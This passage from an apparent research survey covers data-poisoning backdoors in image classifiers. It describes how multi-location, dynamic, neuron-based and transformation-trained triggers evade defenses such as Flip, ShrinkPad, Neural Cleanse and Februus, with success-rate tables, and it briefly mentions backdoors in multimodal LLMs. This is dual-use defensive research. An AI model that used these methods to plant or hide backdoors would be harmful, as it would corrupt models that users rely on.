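| 5 | 91.2 / 100 | 90.8 / 100 |
| 10 | 79.8 / 100 | 81.4 / 100 |
| 15 | 58.1 / 100 | 64.5 / 99.9 |
| 20 | 36.4 / 100 | 46.0 / 99.5 |

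The noise made the networks much worse at recognising objects long before it affected the trigger. At the highest noise level, the network attacked with Blended classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly but still gave the attacker's chosen label for 99.5 percent of the images with the trigger. Even the faint Blended square stands out against this much noise. Where the underlying picture is uniform, the square's white pixels are 0.2 × 255 = 51 brightness levels above its black ones, two and a half times the standard deviation of the strongest noise.

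The colour test randomly changed hue, contrast, brightness or saturation by up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the available or original value. The BadNets attack kept an ASR of 100 percent in every case. The lowest ASR for Blended was 98.4 percent, under the strongest brightness changes. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within a point of its normal value, except under hue changes, which lowered it by up to 6.2 points.

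These transformations failed because they left the trigger where it had been during training and did not alter its appearance enough. Li and colleagues suggest that the weak changes in appearance may be the reason, and the choice of trigger supports this. The BadNets square is black and white, so it has no hue or saturation, and half of the colour tests could not have altered it. Changes of contrast and brightness did alter it, but left a clear difference between its light and dark pixels. A coloured trigger, or one that depended on fine shades, might have been easier to disrupt.

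The experiments therefore do not rule out every defense that changes only appearance, because the auto-encoder also leaves objects in place and it stopped both attacks by rebuilding the image. They show that mild changes of colour and noise, which take little compute, were useless against a high-contrast patch, and that stronger noise lowered accuracy more than a user could accept.

### How far the original claims went

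Li and colleagues called their method's performance competitive with the defenses of the time, but did not claim that it was better or harder to evade. They proposed it as a simple baseline for testing new attacks and defenses, and *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) still compares a new defense with ShrinkPad. ShrinkPad has not always done as well in later tests. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) measured an average ASR of 39.0 percent over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ShrinkPad in place.

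In the paper that proposed Flip and ShrinkPad, Li and colleagues also showed that an attacker can evade both by randomly flipping, shrinking and padding the poisoned images during training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* describes such an attack as easy to design once the attacker knows which transformations the user applies.

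## How do triggers at several locations evade flipping and padding?

Flip and ShrinkPad work by moving a trigger away from the only place where the model learned it. If the model has learned the trigger in several places, the moved trigger may land in another of them and still work. But researchers call different kinds of attack "multi-location", and flipping and padding do not affect them all in the same way.

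### Four designs called "multi-location"

An attacker can stamp several copies of a trigger on one image, as Turner and colleagues did with their four-corner pattern. A network that learns to respond to any single copy will still respond when one copy moves and another stays in place, but a network that responds only to all four together will fail if any copy moves too far. The poisoned training images always contain all four copies, so both rules fit them equally well, and the design alone does not determine which rule the network learns.

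The attacker can also put one copy of the trigger in each poisoned image and vary its position between images, as Xiang and colleagues did with their butterfly. The network then has to respond to a single copy wherever it appears. Flipping or padding a test image doesn't stop the attack if it moves the trigger to or near another position used in training.

Some attacks use several different triggers, each in its own position and often with its own output. *SFIBA* (2025), for example, describes a spatial attack that can make a network assign an image to any class, and it restricts each class's trigger separately. One trigger's position does not help another trigger survive flipping or padding. Suppose a square in the top-left corner makes the network answer "deer" and a cross in the top-right corner makes it answer "ship". A flip moves the square to the top right, where the network has learned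 only the cross, so the square fails. Several attackers who poison the same dataset independently could create this arrangement by accident.

In the last design, the trigger has several parts that must appear together. Guo and colleagues describe a composite attack whose trigger consists of ordinary features from several classes. If every part had to be near its original position, moving any one would stop the attack. A trigger made of ordinary objects may be less sensitive to such moves, because a classifier can recognise those objects in many positions.

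Only the first two designs teach the model one trigger in more than one place. If the copies of a trigger work independently, the attack succeeds when any copy survives the transformation, but if a trigger's parts work only together, all of them must survive.

### What has to be true after the transformation

Suppose that a model has learned a set of pairs (p, a), where the backdoor responds to a trigger with appearance a at location p. The attacker stamps one or more copies on a test image. A transformation then leaves copy i at location p_i′ with appearance a_i′. If the model responds to single copies, the attack still works when

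|p_i′ − p| ≤ r and a_i′ ≈ a, for at least one copy i and one learned pair (p, a)

The number r is the largest displacement, in pixels along either axis, at which the trigger still works. In practice this limit is not sharp, and it varies from trigger to trigger. The condition is still useful because it separates the trigger's location from its appearance, and an attacker has to get both right.

Flipping an image left to right has only one possible result, so two trigger positions are enough to evade it. The positions must be in the same row, at equal distances from the left and right edges. Unless the pattern is symmetrical, the right-hand copy must also be the mirror image of the left-hand one. If both copies are in the image, flipping swaps them and the trigger looks the same as before. If the model learned them in separate images, flipping moves a single copy from one learned position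 to the other.

ShrinkPad is harder to prepare for because its placement is random. If a model recognized the trigger only at the exact positions it had learned, it would need to learn one for each of ShrinkPad-4's 25 placements. If it tolerated a shift of one pixel in each direction, one learned position could cover up to nine placements.

Placing the trigger at several locations does not counter changes in its appearance, however. ShrinkPad shrinks and blurs the trigger as well as moving it, so a copy can land exactly where the model learned to respond to it and still fail to activate the backdoor. An attacker who prepares only for changes of location should therefore defeat Flip completely but ShrinkPad only in part.

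### The four-corner trigger against Flip and ShrinkPad

Turner and colleagues put their pattern in all four corners to help it survive data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images. Their experiments used left-right flips, crops that shifted the image by up to 2 pixels, and a standard rescaling of brightness. An attacker who only supplies data has to stamp the trigger before these changes happen, so a flip or crop can move it or cut part of it off. Turner and colleagues mirrored the pattern as needed in each corner so that a flip would leave the whole trigger unchanged. A crop that cuts into the copies on one side leaves a copy on the other side intact.

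Turner and colleagues compared one-corner and four-corner triggers in an attack on the class "frog". Without augmentation, the two worked about equally well. With augmentation, the one-corner trigger became essentially useless, but the four-corner trigger worked better than before. They suggest that augmentation makes the pictures harder to learn, so the network relies more on the trigger.

The same symmetry helps the attacker when the user flips test images. The table shows attack success rates (%) from *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* for the label-consistent attack with a symmetrical trigger and for BadNets with a square in one corner.

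| Defense | VGG-19, BadNets | VGG-19, label-consistent | ResNet-34, BadNets | ResNet-34, label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.7 |
| Flip | 1.1 | 95.7 | 0.8 | 98.8 |
| ShrinkPad-2 | 22.7 | 67.1 | 14.9 | 24.2 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

Flip had no effect on the label-consistent attack, as expected from the geometry. ShrinkPad-2 stopped less than a third of the attacks on VGG-19 but about three quarters of those on ResNet-34. ShrinkPad-4 stopped nearly all of them on both networks.

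Counting the placements shows how much of this the corners could explain. If ShrinkPad-k puts the small image b pixels from the left edge, the left-hand copies move b pixels to the right and the right-hand copies move k − b pixels to the left. These distances add up to k, so one of them is at most k/2. The same is true of the top and bottom, so some copy is always within k/2 pixels of its original place in each direction. The next table gives the results of this count, which ignores the small change in patch size and assumes all placements are equally likely.

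| Placements in which some copy is | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly in place, one corner | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| Exactly in place, four corners | 4 of 9 (44%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Within one pixel, one corner | 4 of 9 (44%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Within one pixel, four corners | 9 of 9 (100%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

ShrinkPad-2 on VGG-19 gave 67.1 percent, between the 44 percent expected if a copy of the trigger has to be exactly in place and the 100 percent expected if it can be one pixel away. This is plausible, since the BadNets square also still worked on VGG-19 after most one-pixel shifts under ShrinkPad-1.

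The other three success rates are lower than the count predicts, even assuming that a copy has to be exactly in place to work. Under ShrinkPad-2, the attack on ResNet-34 should have succeeded at least 44 percent of the time, but it succeeded only about 24 percent of the time. Under ShrinkPad-4, the expected success rate was at least 16 percent, and the measured rates were 3.7 and 4.8 percent. A copy in the right place was therefore often not enough to activate the backdoor.

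Shrinking may have damaged the pattern, which would also explain why ShrinkPad-4 did so much better than ShrinkPad-2. Alternatively, the networks may have learned to respond to several corners together. When ShrinkPad leaves one copy in place, it moves the other three, so a network that relied on two or more copies would often miss the trigger. The published results cannot separate these explanations, because nobody tested shrinking without movement or removed some of the four copies.

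The comparison with BadNets doesn't isolate the effect of the number of corners, because the label-consistent attack also used fewer poisoned images and labelled them correctly. A fair test would train two networks on the same poisoned images, with the trigger in one corner for the first and in four corners for the second.

The four-corner trigger countered flipping but did not protect the backdoor against defenses in general. In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse cut the label-consistent attack's success rate to 0.7 percent on VGG-19 and 1.4 percent on ResNet-34, and the auto-encoder cut it to 2.3 and 2.1 percent. Fine-pruning was less reliable. It almost eliminated the attack on VGG-19 but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3 to 72.6 percent, and on ResNet-34 it left a success rate of 18.9 percent.

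### Dynamic backdoors

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues varied both the position and the pattern of the trigger from one image to the next. They designed three attacks and tested them on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces).

The simplest such attack is Random Backdoor. For each poisoned image, the attacker fills a small square with random pixel values and places it at a random position from a fixed set. No single pattern appears often enough for the network to depend on it, so the network has to learn something more general, perhaps to label any image with a small patch of noise as "deer".

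The second attack, the Backdoor Generating Network or BaN, replaces the random squares with patterns from a small neural network. This generator turns a list of random numbers into a patch. The attacker trains it together with the classifier, using two losses:

- φ_c, the classifier's error on clean images
- φ_bd, its error in giving the attacker's label to triggered images

Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce φ_c + φ_bd and the generator's weights to reduce φ_bd alone. The generator therefore comes to produce patterns that the classifier can easily learn as triggers.

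Both attacks can cover every class, but they distinguish between target classes by position, so each class needs its own region of the image. The third attack, c-BaN (conditional BaN), avoids this restriction by giving the generator the target class as an extra input. The pattern then indicates the class, so a trigger for any class can appear in any of the chosen positions.

With four possible positions, all three attacks succeeded almost 100 percent of the time. When every CIFAR-10 class was a target, clean accuracy was between 92 and 92.1 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for a clean model.

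Salem and colleagues also transformed the triggered images before classification, so their study is the most direct test of varying trigger positions against flipping and padding. They tested Random Backdoor with one target class and c-BaN with all ten, on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 network. For padding, they added 4 black pixels on every side and then cut out a random 32×32 window. For resizing, they shrank the image to 16×16 and enlarged it again.

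| Transformation | ASR, Random Backdoor | ASR, c-BaN | Clean accuracy lost, Random Backdoor / c-BaN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 93.4% | 88.6% | No significant loss |
| Pad and crop | 89.2% | 73.2% | 0.25 / 0.7 |
| Shrink to half size and enlarge | 57.4% | 66.5% | 15.4 / 15.9 |

More than 88 percent of the attacks still worked after flipping, compared with 1.1 percent for Li and colleagues' static square on the same dataset and type of network. Salem and colleagues did not test a static trigger themselves, so this comparison is between two studies with different triggers. Even so, small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

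Random patterns may have helped as much as varying positions. The mirror image of a random square is another random square that was equally likely to appear during training, so a flipped trigger is still the kind the model was trained on. With c-BaN, the pattern also has to identify the target class, and flipping it could make the model confuse two classes. That might explain the slightly lower success rate, though Salem and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

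The padding result suggests that the networks had learned more than four separate positions. Padding and cropping can shift the image by up to 4 pixels in each direction, which gives 81 possible crops. Only 49 of them, or 60 percent, move the image by 3 pixels or less along both axes. If a trigger worked only within 3 pixels of where it started and no other learned position was nearby, the attack could succeed in at most 60 percent of cases. Random Backdoor succeeded in 89.2 percent. Unless its four positions were close together, the network must have responded to the trigger over a wider area than Li and colleagues' square.

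Padding and cropping resembles ShrinkPad, but it keeps the trigger at its original size and can push part of the image out of the frame. The results therefore show that dynamic triggers can survive shifts of a few pixels, but they don't include a success rate against ShrinkPad-4, which also changes the trigger pattern.

The resizing test shrinks the whole image and then enlarges it, which blurs the trigger but leaves it in the same place. This weakened both attacks more than moving the trigger did, and placing triggers at more positions doesn't protect against blurring. However, resizing isn't a defense to recommend, because it also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean images by more than 15 points.

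Salem and colleagues did not report testing transformations on the versions that use the trigger's position to indicate the target class. Flipping should be more effective against these versions. Suppose the regions for ten classes form two rows of five. Mirroring the image would move a trigger from the first column to the fifth, into another class's region. If the backdoor still activated, the user would get an incorrect answer, but not the one the attacker chose.

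### Dynamic triggers against other defenses

The dynamic attacks also did well against several defenses that do not flip or pad the image. Neural Cleanse classified all the backdoored models as clean. ABS, which looks for neurons with an unusually strong effect on the output, found no backdoors in the CIFAR-10 models. Salem and colleagues think that varying the triggers helped, but they point out that every class was a target. Neural Cleanse looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small compared with the others, so a class may not stand out when all ten have backdoors. These tests therefore do not show how much of the success came from varying the position.

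MNTD, which trains many clean and backdoored models and then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart, was harder to evade. Salem and colleagues built 50 of these classifiers. The dynamic backdoors received much lower suspicion scores than static ones, but at the default threshold, 98 percent of the classifiers detected Random Backdoor and c-BaN, and 74 percent detected BaN. When the attacker trained c-BaN to fool a similar classifier, only one of the 50 detected it.

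STRIP is the defense that overlays other pictures on a test image. To make the triggers easier to disrupt, Salem and colleagues halved the strength of the c-BaN patterns during training. They report that, for some target classes, the predictions for triggered images then varied about as much as those for clean images, so no threshold could separate the two without rejecting many clean images.

Results conflict on whether Februus stops triggers that move. Februus removes the region that most influences the prediction and fills the gap with a generative network. *Februus* (2019) reports that this removed triggers even when the attacker moved them at test time, and concludes that the method does not depend on location. Salem and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of a static attack to 0.25 percent, but left Random Backdoor at about 80.5 percent, BaN at 81.7 percent and c-BaN at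 72 percent. Moving a trigger already used in training is a weaker challenge than varying both pattern and position throughout training, which could explain the difference. Salem and colleagues also had to use a ready-made Februus model for CIFAR-10, because its training code was not public.

They then tried an auto-encoder, the kind of defense that had almost completely stopped Li and colleagues' static attacks on CIFAR-10. Against c-BaN on the same dataset, it lowered accuracy on triggered images by only 25 points, leaving about three quarters of the attacks successful. It also lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points. The auto-encoder worked well on MNIST, where the images are simpler and easier to rebuild without the trigger.

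Other researchers have combined random trigger positions with several target classes, such as Yu, Liu and colleagues in *A multitarget backdooring attack on deep neural networks with random location trigger*. How a flip would affect such an attack depends on whether the class is tied to the pattern or to the position, which is not clear from the title alone.

### RobNet and the claim that it resists defenses

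Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defense-Resistant Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Outsourced Cloud Environment*, designed RobNet, a backdoor attack for a dishonest cloud provider who trains a model for a customer. The provider controls the whole training process and wants the backdoor to survive any checks the customer makes.

In RobNet, the attacker tailors the trigger to the model instead of starting with an arbitrary square. The attacker selects one or more neurons with large weights and activations, then uses gradient descent to change the trigger's pixels until they activate those neurons as strongly as possible. The attacker then trains the model to associate the trigger with the target class. Choosing active neurons is meant to protect the backdoor from pruning, which removes inactive ones.

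The attack also includes what Gong and colleagues call multi-location patching, which is meant to make the model less sensitive to "mild displacement" of the trigger. They also describe versions with several triggers that lead to the same class or to different ones. It is unclear from the abstract whether multi-location patching puts several copies of the trigger in one image or varies its position between images.

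Padding can reasonably be described as mild displacement, but flipping moves a corner patch to the other side of the image. Training with the trigger in several positions around one corner could therefore help it survive padding without helping it survive flipping. Training with positions on both sides of the image could help it survive both.

Gong and colleagues evaluated RobNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs. Their abstract lists pruning, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS as the defenses in the evaluation, but not flipping or padding. RobNet's design makes it reasonable to expect that it would evade those two, but the abstract reports no measurement of this. Guo and colleagues discuss RobNet in the same overview as flipping and shrinking, but they describe its advantage only as a claim that diverse triggers are harder to detect and remove.

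The same group returned to the subject at the NDSS security conference in 2022. Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *ATTEQ-NN*, presented a new attack that puts the trigger on the pixels to which a model pays most attention. They also compared earlier attacks in a table, where they marked five of them as both "multi-location" and resistant to defenses:

- Salem and colleagues' dynamic backdoors
- Li and colleagues' attack with transformed poisoned images
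- the composite attack
- an "input-aware" attack that makes a different scattered pattern for each image
- RobNet

The list mixes several mechanisms, and a composite of ordinary objects, a scattered pattern and a square in a random position may respond differently to a flip. The 2022 paper does not discuss or test flipping and padding as defenses, so the mark for resistance is not evidence about either defense. The classification also contradicts the paper's text, which says that all existing attacks use a fixed trigger mask, as far as its authors know. The table marks Li and colleagues' triggers as invisible, although their BadNets attack stamps an opaque square on the image.

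In the new tests, RobNet resisted only some defenses. It kept a high success rate after pruning, and it evaded STRIP and Neural Cleanse. Gong and colleagues attribute its evasion of Neural Cleanse to the use of several triggers. However, MNTD detected the RobNet models, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) removed most of their backdoors. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's attention patterns. NAD reduced RobNet's success rate from 95.6 to 10.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 99.5 to 5.4 percent on GTSRB.

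*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) also tests RobNet's multi-trigger versions. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, it could distinguish triggered images from clean ones whether the triggers led to the same class or to different classes. Its usual measure for identifying infected classes can fail when more than half the classes are targets, because the infected ones are then no longer outliers. In a test with eight triggers, the infected classes still had much higher underlying scores than the others.

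Some figures in the 2022 paper raise a further doubt about whether its RobNet models used triggers at several locations. At the default settings, RobNet had an ASR of 95.62 percent and a clean accuracy of 88.39 percent on CIFAR-10, and 97.33 and 71.67 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The paper gives the same four figures for a basic attack with a neuron-based square in the bottom-right corner. These RobNet models may therefore have used only one location, in which case the results are evidence about neuron-based triggers but not about multi-location patching.

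### What extra locations cost the attacker

The attacker may have to poison more of the training data. On MNIST, c-BaN needed triggers on 30 percent of the images to work perfectly, and its success rate fell with fewer. Salem and colleagues reduced this to about 10 percent by training the generator in advance on CIFAR-10 and using its triggers to poison the digits. This version still succeeded 100 percent of the time, without control over the victim's training. By comparison, Turner and colleagues had reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 0.15 percent of the images.

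Changing the position is probably not the main reason for this difference. Xiang and colleagues' butterfly worked at random positions with only 0.3 percent of the training images poisoned. They used one pattern and one target class, whereas a c-BaN model had to learn varied patterns for ten classes.

RobNet's results also do not show that triggers at several locations need more poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 32.7 percent with 1 percent of the images poisoned, 65.8 percent with 3 percent and 95.6 percent with 5 percent. BadNets reached about 10 percent with 1 or 3 percent poisoned and 93.9 percent with 5 percent. RobNet's advantage with few poisoned images could come from its neuron-based trigger, and it is again unclear how many locations these models used.

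Several copies are also easier to see. Four 3×3 squares cover 36 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, instead of 9 for one square. Turner and colleagues made the pattern less visible by adding or subtracting a small amount of brightness instead of painting pixels white or black. In an attack on the class "dog", 75 poisoned images were no longer enough for the fainter patterns, but 300 or more were. The attacker can partly make up for this by using a faint trigger in the training data and a strong one at test time. Whenever the faint four-corner trigger succeeded more than 20 percent of the time, the full-strength version raised the rate to almost 100 percent.

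Salem and colleagues found a similar limit for c-BaN. On MNIST, a 5×5 trigger worked perfectly, while smaller ones lowered both the attack's success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The trigger remained as effective when blended into the image at half strength, but lost effectiveness below that. On CIFAR-10, a trigger covering the whole image still succeeded 100 percent of the time at one tenth strength, when it was hardly visible, but a trigger that large could no longer appear in different positions.

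RobNet's triggers were as easy to spot as the BadNets square. In a study, 50 volunteers looked at pairs of images and judged whether either contained a trigger, and they were right 93 percent of the time for both attacks. This may not matter to an attacker who controls the whole training process, because the customer never sees the poisoned training images. But anyone who looked at the attacked test image could still see the trigger.

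Clean accuracy suffered little as long as the number of positions was limited. Salem and colleagues increased the set for c-BaN on CIFAR-10 from 4 positions to 8 and then 16, and clean accuracy stayed at 92 percent with a perfect attack success rate. When they allowed every possible position, both figures dropped significantly. Sixteen positions are more than Flip requires but fewer than ShrinkPad-4's 25 placements, so an attacker who wants to cover all 25 has to rely on the network to tolerate some displacement.

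## What happens when triggers are flipped or shifted during training?

An attacker who picks trigger positions by hand has to work out where Flip or ShrinkPad will put the trigger, and extra positions don't counter the blur from shrinking. Li and colleagues describe a more direct method, which they call an enhanced attack and mark with a plus sign, as in BadNets+. The attacker applies the user's likely transformations to the poisoned images during training, so the model learns the trigger as it will look after the defense has changed it.

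### Training on transformed triggers

The attacker starts with a list of transformations that a user might plausibly apply. Each transformation T_i has a setting θ_i, such as the number of pixels by which to shrink the image. The attacker limits how far each setting can go:

Θ_i = { θ : dist_i(θ, I) ≤ ε_i }

Here I is the identity transformation, which leaves the image unchanged, and dist_i measures how far a setting is from it. A larger ε_i prepares the model for stronger transformations. The transformations run one after another, and θ without an index stands for all their settings together. The attacker then looks for weights w that solve

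min over w of E_θ[ E[ L(C(x; w), y) ] ], with (x, y) drawn from D_poisoned^(T(·; θ)) ∪ D_benign

The inner average is the ordinary backdoor loss, except that every poisoned image has gone through T with the settings θ. The outer average runs over all the settings the attacker allows. To keep this loss low, the model has to classify images with nearly every transformed version of the trigger as "deer", so detecting the trigger in one corner is no longer enough.

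Li and colleagues used a random flip followed by a random ShrinkPad of at most 4 pixels. If the shrinking size is a whole number from 0 to 4, ShrinkPad has 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55 possible outcomes, and the flip doubles this to 110. BadNets had 12,500 poisoned images, so computing the outer average exactly would require processing 1.375 million poisoned images in each pass through the data.

They avoided this by drawing one random setting for each poisoned image. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* describes a new draw each time training uses the image. The shortcut works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

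∇_w E_θ[ L(C(T(x; θ); w), y) ] = E_θ[ ∇_w L(C(T(x; θ); w), y) ]

The gradient for one random setting is therefore noisy but correct on average. Training already tolerates this kind of noise, since it estimates each gradient from a small batch of images (128 in these experiments). No image has to go through all 110 versions either, because every poisoned image carries the same trigger. With 12,500 poisoned images, each version appears about 114 times per pass on average, and training took 164 passes for VGG-19 and 300 for ResNet-34.

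An attacker who only supplies data cannot choose a new random flip and padding each time a poisoned image is used in training, but could transform each image once before submitting it. With thousands of images, every version would still appear many times. However, the black borders from padding would make the poisoned images easier to find.

### Success rates under Flip and ShrinkPad

The table gives the attack success rates (%) of the enhanced attacks. ShrinkPad-4 cut the success rates of the standard versions of the same attacks to between 1.5% and 4.8%.

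| Attack and network | No defense | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets+, VGG-19 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BadNets+, ResNet-34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended+, VGG-19 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 98.7 |
| Blended+, ResNet-34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Label-consistent+, VGG-19 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |
| Label-consistent+, ResNet-34 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

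Neither defense had any measurable effect on BadNets+, and the faint Blended trigger lost at most 1.2 percentage points. Both held up much better than the four-corner trigger, which relied on position alone and was almost completely stopped by ShrinkPad-4. Training on shrunken triggers prepares the network for changes in the trigger's appearance as well as its location.

The enhancement helped the label-consistent attack less, and in some conditions it did harm. Under Flip, the enhanced attack's success rate on VGG-19 was 86.3 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for the standard version. The symmetrical trigger already survived flipping, so the enhancement could not help there. Li and colleagues also point to the small number of poisoned images. They poisoned 1,250 images, a quarter of the deer class, so each of the 110 versions appeared only about 11 times per pass, a tenth as often as in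 BadNets+. The correct labels also made the network less likely to learn the trigger.

Oddly, the label-consistent+ attack on VGG-19 worked better with ShrinkPad than without it. If all shrinking sizes were equally likely, four fifths of the triggers in training were smaller than the original, so the network may have learned the full-size trigger less well. Shrinking also blurs the object, which might weaken its influence on the prediction relative to the trigger's. But each figure comes from a single result, and Li and colleagues did not investigate the difference.

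They compare the attacks only by success rate and do not report the enhanced models' clean accuracy. A network that has to recognise 110 versions of a trigger might make more mistakes on ordinary images, and a noticeable drop in accuracy could make the user suspicious.

### Ruling out the black border as a trigger

The results of this experiment can be misleading if the attacker shrinks and pads only the poisoned images. Nearly all images with black borders are then labelled "deer", so the network can learn that a black border means deer. When a user applies ShrinkPad, every test image gets a black border and the network classifies them all as deer. The measured attack success rate would be close to 100 percent even if the network could no longer recognise the square.

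When Li and colleagues tested the enhanced attacks against the defenses, they applied the same random transformations to the benign training images so that a black border alone would not indicate the target class. Borders then also appeared around correctly labelled frogs, ships and trucks. The high success rates under ShrinkPad are therefore good evidence that the networks recognised the moved and shrunken trigger.

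Unlike the objective above, the control also transforms the benign images. An attacker who fully controls training would have good reason to do the same. If a model labeled every padded image "deer", the user would notice the problem as soon as they tried ShrinkPad. Training on padded images of every class should also make the model more accurate on clean images after padding.

### The contest over shrinking size

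The enhanced attack prepares the model only for the amount of shrinking the attacker chose. Li and colleagues trained enhanced models on images shrunk by up to 4 pixels, then varied how much the defense shrank its inputs. The attack's success rate stayed very high up to 4 pixels and fell sharply beyond that. They conclude that the defender should shrink the image by more than the attacker trained for.

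The defender does not know the maximum shrinking used in training, and the attacker can raise it. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the defense at ShrinkPad-4 and varied this maximum. The attacks' success rates rose from about 0 to almost 100 percent as the maximum approached 4 pixels. BadNets+ and Blended+ stayed at about 100 percent, with or without the defense, when the maximum went past 4 and training covered more shrinking than the defense applied.

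The label-consistent+ attack's success rate without a defense fell steadily as the maximum shrinkage rose, and under ShrinkPad-4 it fell once the maximum had passed 4 pixels. Li and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of poisoned images, and the number of possible versions of each image supports their explanation. With a maximum of 8 pixels, ShrinkPad has 285 possible outcomes, or 570 with the flip. Each version would appear about twice per pass through the training data with 1,250 poisoned images, and about 22 times with 12,500.

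An attacker needs more poisoned images to cover a wider range. This limits someone who can slip only a few into a dataset, but hardly affects someone who runs the training. A defender who shrinks images further loses detail in all of them, and most are clean. ShrinkPad-8 would reduce a CIFAR-10 image to 24×24 pixels, or 56 percent of its original area.

The defender has the advantage of choosing last, because the range of shrinking covered in training is fixed once the model is finished, and a user can try a larger shrink at any time. Flipping has no setting to change, so an attacker who has trained with mirrored triggers has covered it completely.

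The same pattern appears outside image classifiers and with other kinds of preprocessing. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that the attack succeeded less often when the user compressed inputs, blurred them or reduced their colour depth, but that an attacker who anticipated these steps regained most or all of the lost success.

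### What the network responds to

Success rates show that the enhanced trigger works after a transformation, but not how the network processes it, so Li and colleagues examined the models' internal workings in two ways.

Saliency maps mark the most influential pixels. In the standard attacks, ShrinkPad-4 shifted the marked area from the trigger to the object. In the enhanced attacks, the marked area stayed on the trigger before and after ShrinkPad-4. This fits the success rates, although the maps are examples that readers have to judge by eye.

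The second method traces critical data routing paths, the channels in each layer that contribute most to a prediction. It attaches an adjustable gate to the output of every channel and solves

min over Λ of L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ · Σ_i |λ_i|₁, with every gate ≥ 0

f(x) is the network's normal output for the image x, and f(x; Λ) is its output with the gates in place. Λ contains all the gates, and λ_i contains those of layer i. The first term keeps the gated output close to the normal one. The second pushes the gates towards zero, with a strength set by γ. Channels that the prediction doesn't depend on end up closed, and the gates that remain open show the path.

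Li and colleagues traced the paths for 100 benign test images from classes other than deer, for the same images with the trigger, and for the triggered images after a transformation. They then calculated how strongly the paths of each pair were correlated at each layer.

| Pair of images | Standard BadNets | BadNets+ |
|---|---|---|
| Benign and triggered | Different paths | Different paths |
| Benign and transformed triggered | Similar paths | Different paths |
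| Triggered and transformed triggered | Different paths | Similar paths |

Under the standard attack, the network processed a transformed image with the trigger much like an image that had never had one. This suggests that the transformation kept the backdoor from activating. If the backdoor had activated but been outweighed by other evidence, the transformed images' paths should have remained closer to those of the triggered images. Li and colleagues also report that the network labeled the transformed images correctly, though they give no count.

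For BadNets+, the similar paths suggest that the network uses many of the same channels for the trigger whether or not it has been transformed, rather than a separate detector for each of the 110 versions. That would help explain how one network can respond to so many versions, but correlation between paths is indirect evidence. The comparison also includes only BadNets and BadNets+, so it may not apply to the fainter triggers.

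### Does ordinary training do the same by accident?

The random flips and crops of ordinary training also move the trigger if they come after the attacker has stamped it. The person training the model may then unknowingly carry out part of an enhanced attack.

This could not happen in Li and colleagues' experiments, because they stamped the trigger after cropping. Choosing this order requires control of the training, which an attacker who only contributes data doesn't have.

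Turner and colleagues assumed the opposite order when they designed their four-corner trigger. BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset*, a guide to software for comparing attacks and defenses, describes stamping the trigger on untransformed images and storing the results. It defines the training transformations separately, which implies that any random flips or crops act on images that already contain the trigger.

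*SFIBA*, the attack with separate triggers for different classes, also warns that augmentation can move triggers. Translation, rotation, flipping or clipping could put one class's trigger where another class's trigger belongs. To reduce this risk, it reserves a square region for each trigger, twice as wide as the trigger. The gap should help with small shifts, but a flip can move a trigger to the opposite side of the image.

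The positions that ordinary augmentation would teach can be counted. Take the 3×3 corner square and the usual random cropping with 4 pixels of padding, which has 81 possible windows:

- In 25 of them (31 percent), the whole square is visible, between 0 and 4 pixels up and to the left of its original position.
- In 24 (30 percent), the edge of the window cuts off part of the square.
- In 32 (40 percent), the square is gone.

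ShrinkPad-4 can move a corner trigger to the same 25 positions as those in the first group. If the program also flips half of the images, the network also trains on the mirrored square in the opposite corner, where Flip would put it. Ordinary augmentation could therefore train the network to respond to a static trigger in nearly every location that these defenses rely on being new. It would not train the network on the smaller, blurred square that shrinking produces.

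It is less clear whether the network learns the trigger under these conditions. In many of the cropped images, the trigger is damaged or missing, so a cat labelled "deer" is just a labelling error. This may be why augmentation defeated Turner and colleagues' one-corner trigger. If all shifts in their 2-pixel crops were equally likely, only 36 percent of crops (9 of 25) left that trigger whole. The enhanced attack avoids this loss because ShrinkPad never cuts off any part of the image.

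However, Turner and colleagues used a label-consistent attack. A BadNets attack with thousands of wrongly labelled images may well survive the cropping. Neither team tested this combination against Flip or ShrinkPad. A direct test would train two BadNets models, one with augmentation before stamping and one with augmentation after, then flip the test images for both.

Until someone does this, the success rates of about 1 percent under Flip apply to triggers that stayed in one place during training. They may understate the risk to a user who trains with random flips on data from strangers. The order of operations matters less when the trainer is dishonest, because the trainer can use the full enhanced attack.

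### Augmentation that weakens the trigger

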